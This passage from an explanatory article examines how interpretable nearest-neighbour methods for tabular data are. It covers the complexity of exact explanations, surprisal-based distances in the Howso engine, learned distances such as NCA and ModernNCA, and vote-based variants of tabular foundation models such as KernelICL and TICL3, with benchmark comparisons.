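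Both sets are therefore minimal, meaning that removing any feature from either one breaks the guarantee. Only the third feature on its own is a minimum sufficient reason, one with the fewest features possible. The closest counterfactuals are 011 and 101, each two changes away. Any counterfactual must change at least one feature in every sufficient reason, so here it must change the third feature and one of the first two. None of this is visible from the nearest neighbour, which is 000 itself.

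Barceló and colleagues also give an example with images of handwritten digits, each made up of 784 black or white pixels. A 1-NN model trained on 4s and 9s correctly labels a test image as a 4 because its nearest neighbour is a 4. The closest counterfactual, which the model labels as a 9, differs from the test image in 13 pixels, fewer than 2% of the total. Those pixels lie where the shapes of the two digits differ. The neighbouring 4 would only confirm that the two images look alike, while the 13 pixels show what keeps the model from labelling the test image as a 9.

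### How hard these explanations are to compute

The difficulty depends on the distance measure. Barceló and colleagues cover Euclidean distance, city-block distance (the sum of the absolute differences in each feature) and Hamming distance (the number of yes-or-no features on which two cases differ). "Polynomial" in the table means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data.

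| Task | Euclidean | City-block | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the closest counterfactual | polynomial for fixed k | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial for fixed k | polynomial for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | polynomial for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The closest counterfactual is easier to find with Euclidean distance because the points equally far from two stored cases form a flat boundary, so the region with a given label is a collection of flat-sided blocks. Standard methods can quickly find the point in each block closest to the new case, and the closest of these points is the counterfactual. With city-block distance, the boundaries bend, and finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete even when k = 1 and the table contains only two cases, one of each label. The difficulty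 therefore comes entirely from the number of features.

The proof for smallest sufficient reasons uses the known hard problem of choosing the fewest junctions in a road network so that every road has a chosen junction at one end or the other. Barceló and colleagues turn each junction into a yes-or-no feature and each road into a negative stored case, with a 1 for each junction at its ends. For every negative case they add two positive ones, each with one of the two 1s changed to 0. The case to explain is all 0s, and 1-NN labels it positive.

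Suppose a set of features includes at least one end of every road. If those features stay at 0, each negative case has a positive case nearer to the new case, so the prediction cannot change. If the set misses both ends of some road, those two features can change to 1, which makes the new case identical to the stored negative case for that road. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set of junctions that includes an end of every road, and a fast general method for finding one would also solve the road problem quickly.

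An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose own solutions are also quick to check. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method solves every instance of such a problem exactly. Like the results on sums of trees, this limit concerns the worst case, and the proofs use unusually difficult tables. NP-hardness also does not rule out finding a reason slightly longer than the shortest. Barceló and colleagues leave open how well fast methods can approximate the shortest reason.

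A minimal reason is often good enough, and it is easy to find when it is easy to check whether a reason is sufficient. The computer starts with all the features and tries them one at a time, dropping each unless that would break the guarantee. For 1-NN with city-block or Hamming distance, each check is simple. For every stored case with the other label, the computer copies that case's values into the new case for all the features outside the proposed reason, then sees whether the prediction changes. If it never does, the reason is sufficient. The result may depend on the order in which the computer drops features. In the three-feature example, dropping the third feature first leads to the two-feature reason.

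A polynomial method can also be slow. For Euclidean distance, the number of blocks to examine rises steeply with k. A table with 500 cases of each label has 500 blocks for k = 1, about 62 million for k = 3 and 2.6 trillion for k = 5. Barceló and colleagues show that, under a widely held assumption, any exact method for finding counterfactuals will slow down badly as k grows. Using more neighbours usually makes predictions more stable, so even in plain k-NN, improving accuracy can make predictions harder to explain.

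These results complicate the usual ranking of models by readability. By the test that Bassan and colleagues applied to trees, k-NN with Euclidean distance and a small k is easy to check, like a single tree, but k-NN with city-block distance and three neighbours is hard to check, like a vote among many trees. Yet the two versions look equally simple to a person reading the list of neighbours.

Barceló and colleagues also ran tests on a laptop, all with k = 1. For the NP-hard problems they used general-purpose solvers, which search for an exact answer and rule out large groups of possibilities at a time. In the introduction they report explanations in under two minutes for hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases, but in the discussion of the experiments they say up to a thousand cases. Either size would cover many small datasets, but not the records of a lender with a million past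 loans.

Exact explanations can still be unhelpful. A sufficient reason must hold whatever values the remaining features take, so it may need to list many features just to rule out combinations no real applicant would have. A counterfactual depends on the same distance measure as the prediction. In the earlier example with unscaled numbers, the model predicted that a 40-year-old earning $50,000 would default. The closest counterfactual is someone who earns about $1,250 more and is 20 years younger, because when a year counts the same as a dollar, losing 20 years is a smaller change than earning another $21. The applicant can't act on this, but the lender can see from it that the distance measure needs to change.

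## Improving the distance measure without a neural network

The lender in the last example could rescale age and income by hand, but k-NN doesn't specify how large a difference in income should count as much as one year of age. Hazard and colleagues tried to remove the need for this choice. Their 2019 method changes only k-NN's distance measure, building the new one in several steps.

### A distance that ignores scale

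They begin with Minkowski distance, a family of measures that includes Euclidean and city-block distance. To compute it, take the gap between two cases in each feature, raise every gap to a power p, average the results, and take the p-th root:

d = (w₁g₁ᵖ + w₂g₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

Here g₁ is the gap in the first feature and w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, p = 2 ranks cases as Euclidean distance does, and p = 1 ranks them as city-block distance does. The higher p is, the more the largest gap outweighs the smaller ones. Earlier research had suggested that values of p below 1 separate near cases from far ones better when there are many features. Hazard and colleagues took the limit as p approaches zero.

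For p close to zero, gᵖ is approximately 1 + p ln g. The weighted average is then about 1 + p(w₁ ln g₁ + w₂ ln g₂ + …), and its p-th root approaches e raised to the sum in brackets, which is the weighted geometric mean of the gaps. With two equally weighted features, it is the square root of the product of the two gaps.

The geometric mean ranks cases in the same order whatever units the features have, so nobody has to choose a scale. Switching from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies every income gap by 1,000 and every distance by √1,000, so the nearest case stays the nearest. In the earlier example of the 40-year-old with an income of $50,000 and past applicants A, B and C, the nearest by Euclidean distance on the raw numbers was B, who is 25 years older. The geometric mean on the same numbers is √(1 × 2,000) = 44.7 for A, √(25 × 500) = 111.8 for B and 54.8 for C, so A is the nearest.

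Oddly, because only ratios matter, cutting an age gap from two days to one brings two people closer by the same factor as cutting it from 20 years to ten.

### Why one exact match breaks it

Suppose the lender's records also contain applicant D, who was 40, earned $150,000 and defaulted. The age gap is zero, so the product of the gaps is zero. D becomes the nearest case despite the $100,000 difference in income, and a 1-NN model would predict default. Exact matches are common in real tables, especially in categorical columns. If one column records the type of employment, all salaried applicants are at distance zero from one another.

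The same flaw makes distances inconsistent. If X and Y are the same age, and Y and Z have the same income, then Y is at distance zero from both X and Z, yet X and Z may differ greatly in both features. Hazard and colleagues concede in a footnote that their limit is not a metric, because it breaks the rule that the direct distance between two points can't exceed the distance through a third.

Their repair is to treat each recorded value as uncertain. If two values are both recorded as 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the true values probably differ. For normally distributed errors, the expected difference is about 11.3. Banerjee, Hazard and colleagues (2023), in *Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning*, derive a formula for errors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails:

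expected gap = g + ½e^(−g/b)(3b + g)

In this formula, g is the recorded gap and b is the typical error. When g is zero, the expected gap is 1.5b, so a recorded gap of zero no longer makes the whole product zero. When g is many times larger than b, the second term is nearly zero and the expected gap is nearly g.

Suppose the typical error is five years for age and $10,000 for income. The four past applicants then compare as follows.

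| Past applicant | Outcome | Age gap (years) | Income gap ($ thousand) | Geometric mean of recorded gaps | Geometric mean of expected gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 10.68 |
| B | defaulted | 25 | 0.5 | 3.54 | 19.42 |
| C | repaid | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 10.72 |
| D | defaulted | 0 | 100 | 0 | 27.39 |

D's expected age gap is 7.5 years, and √(7.5 × 100) is 27.4, so D moves from nearest to farthest. A and C are now almost tied, because the $1,000 difference between them is small compared with a typical error of $10,000.

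### Estimating the errors and weighting the features

Lenders rarely know the measurement error in their own records, so the computer estimates an error for each feature from the table. It hides one applicant's age, predicts it from the other data, and measures how far off the prediction is. It does this for every applicant and averages the errors, then does the same for income and every other column.

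This is circular, because predicting the hidden ages requires distances, and the distances require the errors. Hazard and colleagues start from a rough guess, the smallest nonzero gap in each column. They compute distances, use them to estimate new errors, and then recompute the distances with those errors. They report that the estimates settle after three or four rounds.

Banerjee and colleagues also use the errors as weights. They assume that prediction errors follow an exponential distribution with mean r, the average error for the feature, so the probability of an error larger than v is e^(−v/r). Information theory defines the surprisal of an event as minus the logarithm of its probability, so the surprisal here is v/r. If the average error for income is $10,000, a gap of $20,000 has a surprisal of 2, and if the average error for age is five years, a gap of five years has a surprisal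 of 1. Dividing by the average error puts years and dollars on a common scale. It is also less sensitive to extreme values than dividing by the range, since one extreme income has little effect on an average over thousands of errors.

Each feature's weight is 1/rᵖ. In the geometric-mean version, p is zero, so every feature has a weight of 1 and the error estimates affect the distance only through the expected gaps.

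When p is above zero, columns that can be predicted well from the rest of the table get larger weights. Banerjee and colleagues present this as a way to reduce the influence of noisy features, but a column can be easy to predict and still have nothing to do with repayment. For example, fifty columns containing variants of an address predict one another closely, so their errors are small and their weights are large. For a model with a fixed label to predict, Banerjee and colleagues suggest also adjusting the weights by how much each feature contributes to accuracy.

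### Conviction

Even an applicant unlike anyone in the records has a nearest neighbour, so a list of neighbours does not show whether they are close compared with typical distances in the table. Hazard and colleagues address this with a ratio they call conviction, the expected surprisal divided by the observed surprisal. A value of 1 means a case is about as surprising as usual, a value near zero means it is very surprising, and a very high value means it is almost redundant.

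Banerjee and colleagues define several versions of conviction. Similarity conviction, a simpler version, compares distances directly. Suppose an applicant's three nearest neighbours are at distances of 2, 3 and 6. The harmonic mean of these distances, which gives the most influence to the shortest, is 3. If the same calculation gives an average of 1.5 for the neighbours, the applicant's similarity conviction is 1.5/3, or 0.5, which means the applicant lies in a sparser area than the neighbours. Residual conviction compares a model's usual error on similar cases with its error on the case in question. If a model is typically wrong by $5,000 about the incomes of similar applicants and by $20,000 about this one, the residual conviction is 0.25.

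Neither ratio measures the chance that a prediction is right. Hazard and colleagues warn that a prediction with high conviction may still be unreliable if errors are large in that part of the data.

Banerjee and colleagues tested conviction as an anomaly detector on 20 datasets, flagging every case with a value below 0.7. Similarity conviction had the highest average F1 score, 0.49, compared with 0.45 for the best competitor, a neural network. The F1 score measures how well a method finds anomalies without raising false alarms. But the results varied widely, and on a diabetes dataset where 35% of the cases were anomalies, similarity conviction scored 0.01. A lender could use a low value as a reason to examine an application more closely, but could not rely on a normal value to rule out an anomaly.

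### How much accuracy the new distance adds

Both papers test the method on public datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. R² is the share of the variation in a numerical label that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. LightGBM is a popular program for gradient-boosted trees. The two papers use different datasets, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

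| Method | 2019 accuracy (78 datasets) | 2019 R² (97 datasets) | 2023 accuracy (146 datasets) | 2023 R² (162 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard k-NN | 76% | 0.53 | 79.3% | 0.725 |
| k-NN with the new distance | 78% | 0.66 | 82.2% | 0.857 |
| Random forest | 79% | 0.77 | 81.4% | 0.855 |
| Gradient boosting | not tested | not tested | 82.0% | 0.864 |
| LightGBM | not tested | not tested | 81.9% | 0.819 |

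In 2019 the new distance closed about two-thirds of the gap to random forests in classification and about half in regression. Hazard and colleagues also tried powers between zero and one, which did less well, at 77% in classification and 0.57 in regression. Part of the remaining gap in regression may arise because k-NN averages stored labels and so can't extrapolate beyond their range, however well it chooses neighbours.

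By 2023 the method performed about as well as boosted trees. Its improvement over standard k-NN is more convincing, because Banerjee and colleagues also tuned the standard version, trying eleven values of k and both common distances. The improvement suggests that much of k-NN's disadvantage on such tables came from a poor distance measure, and that a fairly small change to the method can remove most of it.

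The lead over boosted trees is weaker evidence. It is 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, and LightGBM had the higher Matthews correlation coefficient (0.653 against 0.645), a stricter measure that accounts for every kind of classification error. Banerjee and colleagues also did little tuning of the tree methods, varying only the number of trees in gradient boosting and running LightGBM with a fixed 100 trees. A single simulated dataset, on which LightGBM scored −2.33, also lowers its average R², which would otherwise be 0.838.

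The choice of datasets also matters. More than half of the 146 classification datasets have fewer than 1,000 rows, and the largest has about 28,000. Of the 162 regression datasets, 127 belong to three families of artificial data. In one of these families, most tables have 100,000 rows generated from a physics formula with at most three features, so a stored case is nearly always very close to the new one. Random forests and LightGBM also score above 0.99 on almost all of these tables, so the tables do little to distinguish the strong methods from one another. At least two of the regression datasets appear twice under different numbers.

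Diveplane, later renamed Howso, sells products based on this method, and six of the 2023 paper's seven authors worked there. That is a reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Neither paper includes a tabular foundation model (a pre-trained network such as TabPFN), so "state of the art" in the 2023 paper means performance at the level of boosted trees.

### The Howso Engine

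Diveplane renamed itself Howso in September 2023 and released its engine as open-source software, as WRAL TechWire reported in *Raleigh AI startup Diveplane rebrands as Howso, pivots to open source* (2023). Anyone can now run the method on their own data. Howso describes the engine as "natively and fully explainable".

*A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version, which replaces the geometric mean with a sum. For each feature, the engine divides the expected gap by the typical error and subtracts 1.5, so that identical values score zero. It adds up the results and gives each stored case a weight of e raised to minus the total. In the loan example, the totals are 0.02 for A, 0.03 for C, 3.5 for B and 8.5 for D, which give weights of 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.0002. The engine stops adding neighbours once the next would contribute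 less than about 5%, so only A and C determine the prediction. The number of neighbours can therefore differ between applicants.

The 2025 version also estimates how useful each feature is for predicting a particular label, and it divides this influence among duplicates. If a label is the sum of two independent features and the table contains ten copies of the second, those copies should share half the influence equally. This deals with the problem of the 50 address columns, though Hazard and colleagues call their method for dividing influence an approximation.

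On 145 classification datasets, the engine's default version, which uses the same settings whichever column it predicts, reached 80.7% accuracy. XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, reached 82.9%. The engine matched this figure only after its settings were tuned for the specific label, by searching over four values of p, values of k from 3 to 144, and two ways of weighting the features. On 258 regression datasets, both the default and tuned versions had a higher average R² than XGBoost and LightGBM. In a separate test on 27 classification datasets, plain k-NN reached 79.6%, the engine 81.9% and LightGBM 83.5%, so the engine closed a little over half of the gap.

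These tests also come from the company. The 2025 paper cites a 2024 study by Ling and colleagues as outside support, but that study compares methods for generating synthetic data, which is a different task from prediction.

### What a person can still read

The case-level explanation remains complete. A lender can still name the past applicants behind a prediction, look up their outcomes and see how much weight each one had. The model has few additional parts. A table with 20 features needs 20 typical errors, possibly 20 measures of usefulness and a handful of settings, whereas boosted trees may contain thousands of questions. Each typical error is also easy to understand because it is in the feature's own units, such as five years or $10,000.

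The new distance is harder to check than Euclidean distance, which a person can calculate from two rows alone. It also requires the typical errors, which depend on the whole table. With 10,000 rows and 20 features, one round of the 2019 procedure takes 200,000 predictions, each of which compares one row with all the others. In 2025, Hazard and colleagues reduced this work by sampling rows, but they report that the estimates can depend on the starting values for some data, and they describe the best way to compute them as an open problem. Two analysts with the same table could therefore get different errors, and perhaps different neighbours.

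Corrections also become less local, as they do when a lender scales features by their range. Deleting a mistaken record slightly changes the typical errors, and therefore every distance, unless the lender keeps the old estimates.

Feature-level explanations are easier to produce than with most models, because the computer can leave a column out of the distance without retraining. The engine compares predictions with and without a feature across many combinations of the others. Hazard and colleagues tested this on data where one column was a near-copy of another. SHAP, a popular post hoc method that divides a prediction among the features, gave one of the two columns no importance in a LightGBM model, and which one depended on their order in the table. The engine gave importance to both. But SHAP described the model accurately, because the model did ignore one column. The engine measures how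 informative each column is in the data, averaged over many combinations of features, most of which played no part in the actual prediction.

The 2025 distance probably doesn't make the exact explanations that Barceló and colleagues study any easier to find. When gaps are much larger than the typical errors, it behaves like city-block distance on rescaled features, for which even the closest counterfactual is hard to find. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing interpretability more may reduce accuracy somewhat, because the model then relies less on coincidental correlations in the data.

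## Nearest neighbours chosen by a neural network

The Howso Engine's distance gives each column a typical error that a lender can look up. Other researchers learn the distance from the labels, adjusting it until nearby cases predict one another's outcomes well. The prediction can still be a weighted average of past labels, however complicated the distance becomes. An early learned distance had a few hundred adjustable numbers for a table with 20 features, while recent ones come from neural networks with millions.

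### Neighbourhood Components Analysis

It is hard to improve the distance in ordinary k-NN by small steps. Most slight changes leave every case with the same neighbours, so accuracy doesn't move at all, and then one neighbour replaces another and accuracy jumps. In 2004, Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, got round this by making the choice of neighbour random. In their method, known as NCA, each training case picks one other case and copies its label, and nearby cases are more likely picks. The probability that case i picks case j is

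pᵢⱼ = exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axₖ‖²)

Here xᵢ is the list of case i's features, A is a matrix that turns features into new coordinates, and the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The sum covers every case except i, so a case can't copy its own label. Adding up pᵢⱼ over the cases that share i's label gives the probability that i gets the right label. Training adjusts A to maximise the total of these probabilities over the whole table. The total changes smoothly with A, so many small adjustments can improve it.

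Suppose a borrower repaid, and the table holds only two other borrowers. One repaid, and differs from the first borrower by 0.1 in debt and by 1 in a column of random numbers. The other defaulted, and differs by 1 in debt and by 0.1 in the random column. Both are at a squared distance of 1.01 on the raw numbers, so the first borrower gets the right label half the time. If A doubles debt and halves the random column, the squared distances become 0.29 and 4.00, and the probability of the right label rises to 98%. Over a whole table, this kind of training shrinks the columns that don't help with prediction.

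A matrix that only rescales columns is as easy to read as a list of weights. A full matrix also gives a weight to each pair of columns, so a gap in debt can count for more or less depending on the gap in income. With 20 features, there are 210 weights in total. A person can still calculate any one distance from them, though few people could hold them all in mind. The boundary between two stored cases is still flat in the original features, so the quick method that Barceló and colleagues describe for finding the closest counterfactual still works.

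Training also sets the overall scale of A, which determines how many cases influence a prediction. Multiplying every entry of A by ten makes all distances ten times as long, which concentrates the probability on the nearest cases, while shrinking A spreads it over more of them. NCA predicted at least as well as the other linear distances that Goldberger and colleagues tried on five small public datasets and a set of handwritten digits, averaged over 40 random splits. They also pointed out that a neural network could replace A.

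### ModernNCA and TabR

Ye, Yin and colleagues returned to NCA twenty years later in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (2024). They first improved the linear version, testing each change on 27 classification datasets. They let A produce more coordinates than there are features, trained it on small random batches of cases, and maximised the logarithm of the probability that each case is labelled correctly. To make predictions, they replaced the usual count of the k nearest labels with a weighted vote of all the cases, as in training. When they ranked the successive versions alongside a standard neural network, the linear version's average rank improved from 4.40 to 2.96, where lower is better, and the network's was 3.00. So a linear distance with a vote was about as accurate as a network that classified the cases directly.

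Their second step was to replace A with a neural network, φ, which turns each case into an embedding. The result, ModernNCA, predicts by

ŷ = Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xⱼ)‖) / Σₗ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xₗ)‖)

For a loan, yⱼ is 1 if past borrower j repaid and 0 otherwise, so ŷ is the share of the vote for repayment. The formula is the same as in 2004, except that the distance is not squared. During training, the computer saves time by comparing each case with a random sample of the others instead of all of them. Samples of 30% to 50% also gave more accurate models than the full table. Every stored case votes when the model makes a prediction.

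Ye and colleagues compared ModernNCA with 20 other methods on 300 datasets, tuning each method for 100 rounds. ModernNCA did significantly better than CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees, on 114 datasets, worse on 105 and tied on 81. It beat plain k-NN on 79% of datasets and lost on 14%. A vote of past labels can therefore match boosted trees on tabular data when a neural network learns the distance measure.

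*TabR* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2023) had already combined a learned distance with a less readable final step. It finds the 96 stored cases whose embeddings are nearest to the new case's. Each neighbour contributes a list of numbers that combines an encoding of its label with a correction, which a small network computes from the difference between the neighbour and the new case. TabR adds the weighted total of these lists to the new case's embedding, and another network turns the result into a prediction. TabR could therefore predict default for an applicant whose 96 neighbours all repaid, and the list of neighbours would not show why.

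TabR's extra machinery did not make it more accurate than ModernNCA. On the same 300 datasets, ModernNCA was better on 123, worse on 69 and tied on the rest. But a vote among neighbours needs a suitable measure of distance. *Localized TabICLv2* (2026) reports that a pre-trained network given the retrieved neighbours predicted better than a plain majority vote of nearest neighbours on 37 of 38 datasets. On one set of credit records, the network ranked a randomly chosen person who got into difficulty as a higher risk than one who didn't 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the vote. ModernNCA probably avoids much of this loss of accuracy because it is trained to learn a distance that suits the vote.

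### Giving a tabular foundation model a vote

ModernNCA must be trained again for each table. TabICL, a tabular foundation model, has already been trained on synthetic tables to predict from any labelled rows it is given. It turns a new row into an embedding of 512 numbers, and a small output network turns the embedding into a prediction. KernelICL, introduced in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), replaces the output network with a vote among the labelled rows.

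TabICL processes stored rows with their labels and new rows without labels, so a stored applicant and a new one with identical records would get different embeddings, and the distance between them would not be meaningful. KernelICL therefore passes the stored rows through the last stage a second time, as if they were new, and measures the distances from new rows to these second embeddings. For large tables, this roughly doubles the time needed to compute the embeddings.

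KernelICL can turn distances into votes in several ways. The Gaussian version gives a stored case at distance d a weight of exp(−γd²), where γ sets how quickly the weight falls. The k-NN version gives the k nearest cases equal votes. The embeddings come from fine-tuning TabICL on 320,000 synthetic tables with the Gaussian version. The k-NN version reuses them because the selection of k neighbours still changes in jumps.

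Miftachov and colleagues rank methods by four levels of interpretability, each adding a condition to the one before.

| Level | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, opaque | None: any computation may produce the prediction | TabICL with its output network |
| 1, mechanistic | The prediction is a weighted average of training labels | SoftKNN-ICL, an earlier method that embeds new and stored cases differently |
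| 2, geometric | New and stored cases go through the same embedding | KernelICL with weights based on alignment instead of distance |
| 3, distance-based | Weights depend only on distance in the embedding, and nearer cases never get less | Plain k-NN, ModernNCA, KernelICL with the Gaussian or k-NN rule |

By this definition, TabR belongs at level 0, although it retrieves neighbours. The scale is useful for separating methods whose neighbours determine the prediction from methods that only use them as an input. It does not measure whether a person can understand the embedding, so plain k-NN on three meaningful columns and KernelICL on 512 unnamed numbers both reach the top level.

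### How many cases a prediction rests on

A weighted average of 10,000 labels is simple arithmetic, but nobody can read 10,000 loan files. To measure this, Miftachov and colleagues use the perplexity of the weights, which Goldberger and colleagues had already treated as a measure of how many neighbours their method consulted. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the effective number of neighbours is

exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

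Five cases with a weight of 0.2 each give an effective number of 5. Two cases with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4, because the second adds little. The measure can hide an uneven spread of weights. If one case has half the weight and 500 others share the rest equally, the effective number is 45, though a reader would learn much more from the first case than from any other.

KernelICL was tested on 55 datasets, each with two possible labels. The table's last column gives the effective number of neighbours as a share of the training cases.

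| Method | Average accuracy | Effective share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, single model | 83.05% | – |
| TabICL with a retrained output network | 82.91% | – |
| KernelICL, Gaussian | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| KernelICL, k-NN with k chosen for each dataset | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| ModernNCA | 81.48% | – |
| CatBoost | 81.47% | – |
| KernelICL, k-NN with k = 5 | 81.28% | 0.28% |
| XGBoost | 80.99% | – |

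Miftachov and colleagues conclude that inspectable predictions come at "negligible accuracy cost", and their results support this. The k-NN version, which replaces the output network with an average of labels, is 0.12 percentage points less accurate than the retrained output network. This is the fairest comparison, because both went through the same fine-tuning. The k-NN version is 0.26 points less accurate than the original single model, which means 26 more errors in 10,000 predictions.

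But a person may not be able to inspect an average of so many labels. In a table with 10,000 training rows, 11.9% is 1,189 cases. At a minute each, a loan officer would need about 20 hours to read the cases behind one decision. The Gaussian version would involve the equivalent of about 2,860 cases. Showing only the five nearest cases would not solve the problem, because they would account for only 0.4% of the 1,189 equal votes.

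The share for a particular table of 10,000 rows could well be lower. The 11.9% figure is an average over 55 datasets, with training sets of 491 to about 83,000 rows. The best k usually becomes a smaller fraction of the data as the data grows, in line with what Fix and Hodges proved about the method in 1951. Even 2% of 10,000 rows would be 200 cases, and 11.9% of the smallest training set is 58.

Fixing k at 5 makes the list short enough to read but lowers accuracy to 81.28%. That is 1.77 points below the single TabICL model, and about a tenth more errors. Five neighbours also give only a crude probability, since the share who repaid must be a multiple of 20%. Miftachov and colleagues acknowledge that a spread of 11% to 29% may be too much for a person to inspect, and suggest that users choose a smaller k and accept some loss of accuracy. Their claim of negligible loss of accuracy therefore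 holds for the form of the prediction, but not for a list that someone could read.

Despite this loss, KernelICL with five neighbours was within 0.2 points of CatBoost's average accuracy and slightly ahead of XGBoost's, with both programs on default settings. Both had better average ranks than KernelICL, which suggests that large leads on a few datasets raised its average accuracy. Plain k-NN was about five points less accurate than KernelICL when both used similarly few cases. A lender who insists on seeing every case used in a prediction can therefore get roughly the accuracy of untuned boosted trees, provided the lender accepts neighbours chosen by a neural network.

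### The diabetes case study

Miftachov and colleagues examined what the network treats as similar, using a dataset on diabetes among Pima women with eight features and 154 test cases. With k = 5, KernelICL classified 75.3% of the test cases correctly and plain k-NN 68.8%, a difference of ten people. They then measured how far each person was from her five neighbours on each feature, relative to the average across features.

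KernelICL's neighbours were much closer than plain k-NN's in blood glucose (a relative distance of 0.59, compared with 1.21) and body mass index (0.81, compared with 1.17), but farther away in insulin (1.11, compared with 0.71) and skin thickness (1.18, compared with 0.71). Medical research identifies glucose and body mass index as the main risk factors, so a doctor would probably find KernelICL's neighbours more relevant.

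Anyone with a table and a list of neighbours can run this check, and it recovers some of the feature-level information that the embedding hides. But it describes the neighbours on average and doesn't explain why the network matched one particular patient with another. Miftachov and colleagues say that clinical validation would have to establish whether the result agrees with medical knowledge because the network has learned causes. A network that only grouped people by their predicted risk would also give them neighbours with similar glucose, because glucose is a strong predictor of diabetes.

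### A separate linear rule for each case

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a network's neighbours for a different purpose. Their method, TICL3, produces a small linear model for each new case, which supplies a feature-level explanation. It works in five steps:

1. TabICLv2, the successor to TabICL, gives every training row an embedding and a predicted probability for each label. It does this in five batches, each time reading only the labels of the other four, so that it never sees a row's own label.
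2. The computer fits one linear model to these predicted probabilities across the whole table.
3. When a new case arrives, the computer finds the 400 training rows whose embeddings point in the most similar direction, and gives the more similar ones more weight.
4. It fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those 400 rows.
5. It adds the two models together and applies the result to the new case.

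Suppose the shared model lowers the repayment score by 0.010 for each percentage point of debt, and the correction for one applicant lowers it by another 0.005 per point. If the applicant's debt is ten points above the average, debt lowers the score by 0.15. The contributions of all the columns, plus a baseline, add up exactly to the score. TICL3 then cuts off scores below 0 or above 1 and rescales the rest to obtain probabilities.

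Across 386 evaluations in four collections of classification datasets, TICL3 was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266. Eisenberg and colleagues ran CatBoost with fixed settings and used at most 1,600 training rows, so the comparison covers small tables and untuned trees. Across all four collections, accuracy averaged about 84.5% for TabICLv2, 83.4% for TICL3, 82.1% for CatBoost and 81.9% for KernelICL with 20 neighbours. In KernelICL's own tests, short lists of neighbours were also close to boosted trees in accuracy.

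TICL3's accuracy depends heavily on the neighbours. On ten datasets, the shared linear model scored 76.1% alone and 89.9% with the correction. But 400 neighbours are too many for a person to read, and in a table of 1,600 rows they make up a quarter of the data. Using 30 neighbours instead raised accuracy on those ten datasets by 1.3 points but made the ranking of features less reliable. Removing the features ranked most important first lowered the predicted probability less consistently than it did with 400 neighbours.

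The linear rule also does not show why those rows were chosen as neighbours. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions describe the final score but not how each feature affected the embedding, the choice of neighbours or the fitted coefficients. A feature with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced the prediction.

One of their synthetic tests shows how this can happen. Each case had 11 features, and the sign of the eleventh decided which of two rules produced the label. If the network finds neighbours that all have the same sign as the new case, the eleventh feature does little to explain differences within the group, so it may get a coefficient near zero. The same could happen with a loan table if income matters for employees, savings matter for the self-employed, and all 400 neighbours of a self-employed applicant are also self-employed. The explanation would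 list savings but leave out self-employment, even though self-employment is the reason savings matter for this applicant.

Over four such tests, TICL3's top-ranked features overlapped with the true ones at an average F1 score of 0.54. LIME, a post hoc method that fits a linear model around a single case, scored 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2. Eisenberg and colleagues present the post hoc results for reference only, since LIME's scores don't produce any prediction. That distinction is fair, but in these tests LIME would have better served a reader who wants to know what drives the outcome in the data. TICL3's advantage is that its coefficients are exactly those that produced its own score.

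### When similarity is itself a black box

A loan officer using plain k-NN can spot a bad match, such as a 65-year-old for a 40-year-old. If KernelICL produces the same match, the officer can't tell whether it is an error or whether the two really are alike in some combination of columns the network picked up, because the numbers in the embedding have no plain meaning. The exact counterfactuals that remain available with a linear distance don't help either, because the boundaries between cases are no longer flat in the original features.

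The list of neighbours also leaves out some of the cases that influenced the prediction. In plain k-NN with a fixed scale, a stored borrower outside the k nearest has no effect. TabICL uses the labels of all the stored rows to compute each embedding. If the lender corrects one borrower's label from default to repaid, every embedding can shift slightly, and an apparently unrelated applicant may get different neighbours. Correcting a label in ModernNCA's stored table changes only the votes, but the network was trained on the wrong label, which still affects it until the lender retrains it.

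A more serious objection is that the network may group cases by the answer it has already predicted. Suppose it has in effect predicted that an applicant will default, and its embedding puts all the likely defaulters together. The nearest stored cases will then be defaulters, and their vote will predict default. The lender would take these neighbours as the evidence for the prediction, even though the network selected them because it had already predicted default.

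Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, provide evidence that something like this happens in TabICLv2. On 49 classification datasets, the full model scored 86.4%. They discarded its output network, averaged the final embeddings of the stored cases with each label, and gave each new case the label of the nearest average. This scored 85.4%, and a vote of the five nearest neighbours scored 85.6%. If a single average for each label predicts almost as well as the individual neighbours, which members of the group are nearest can make little difference to the prediction. Beyer and colleagues described the same situation for tight clusters in ordinary data.

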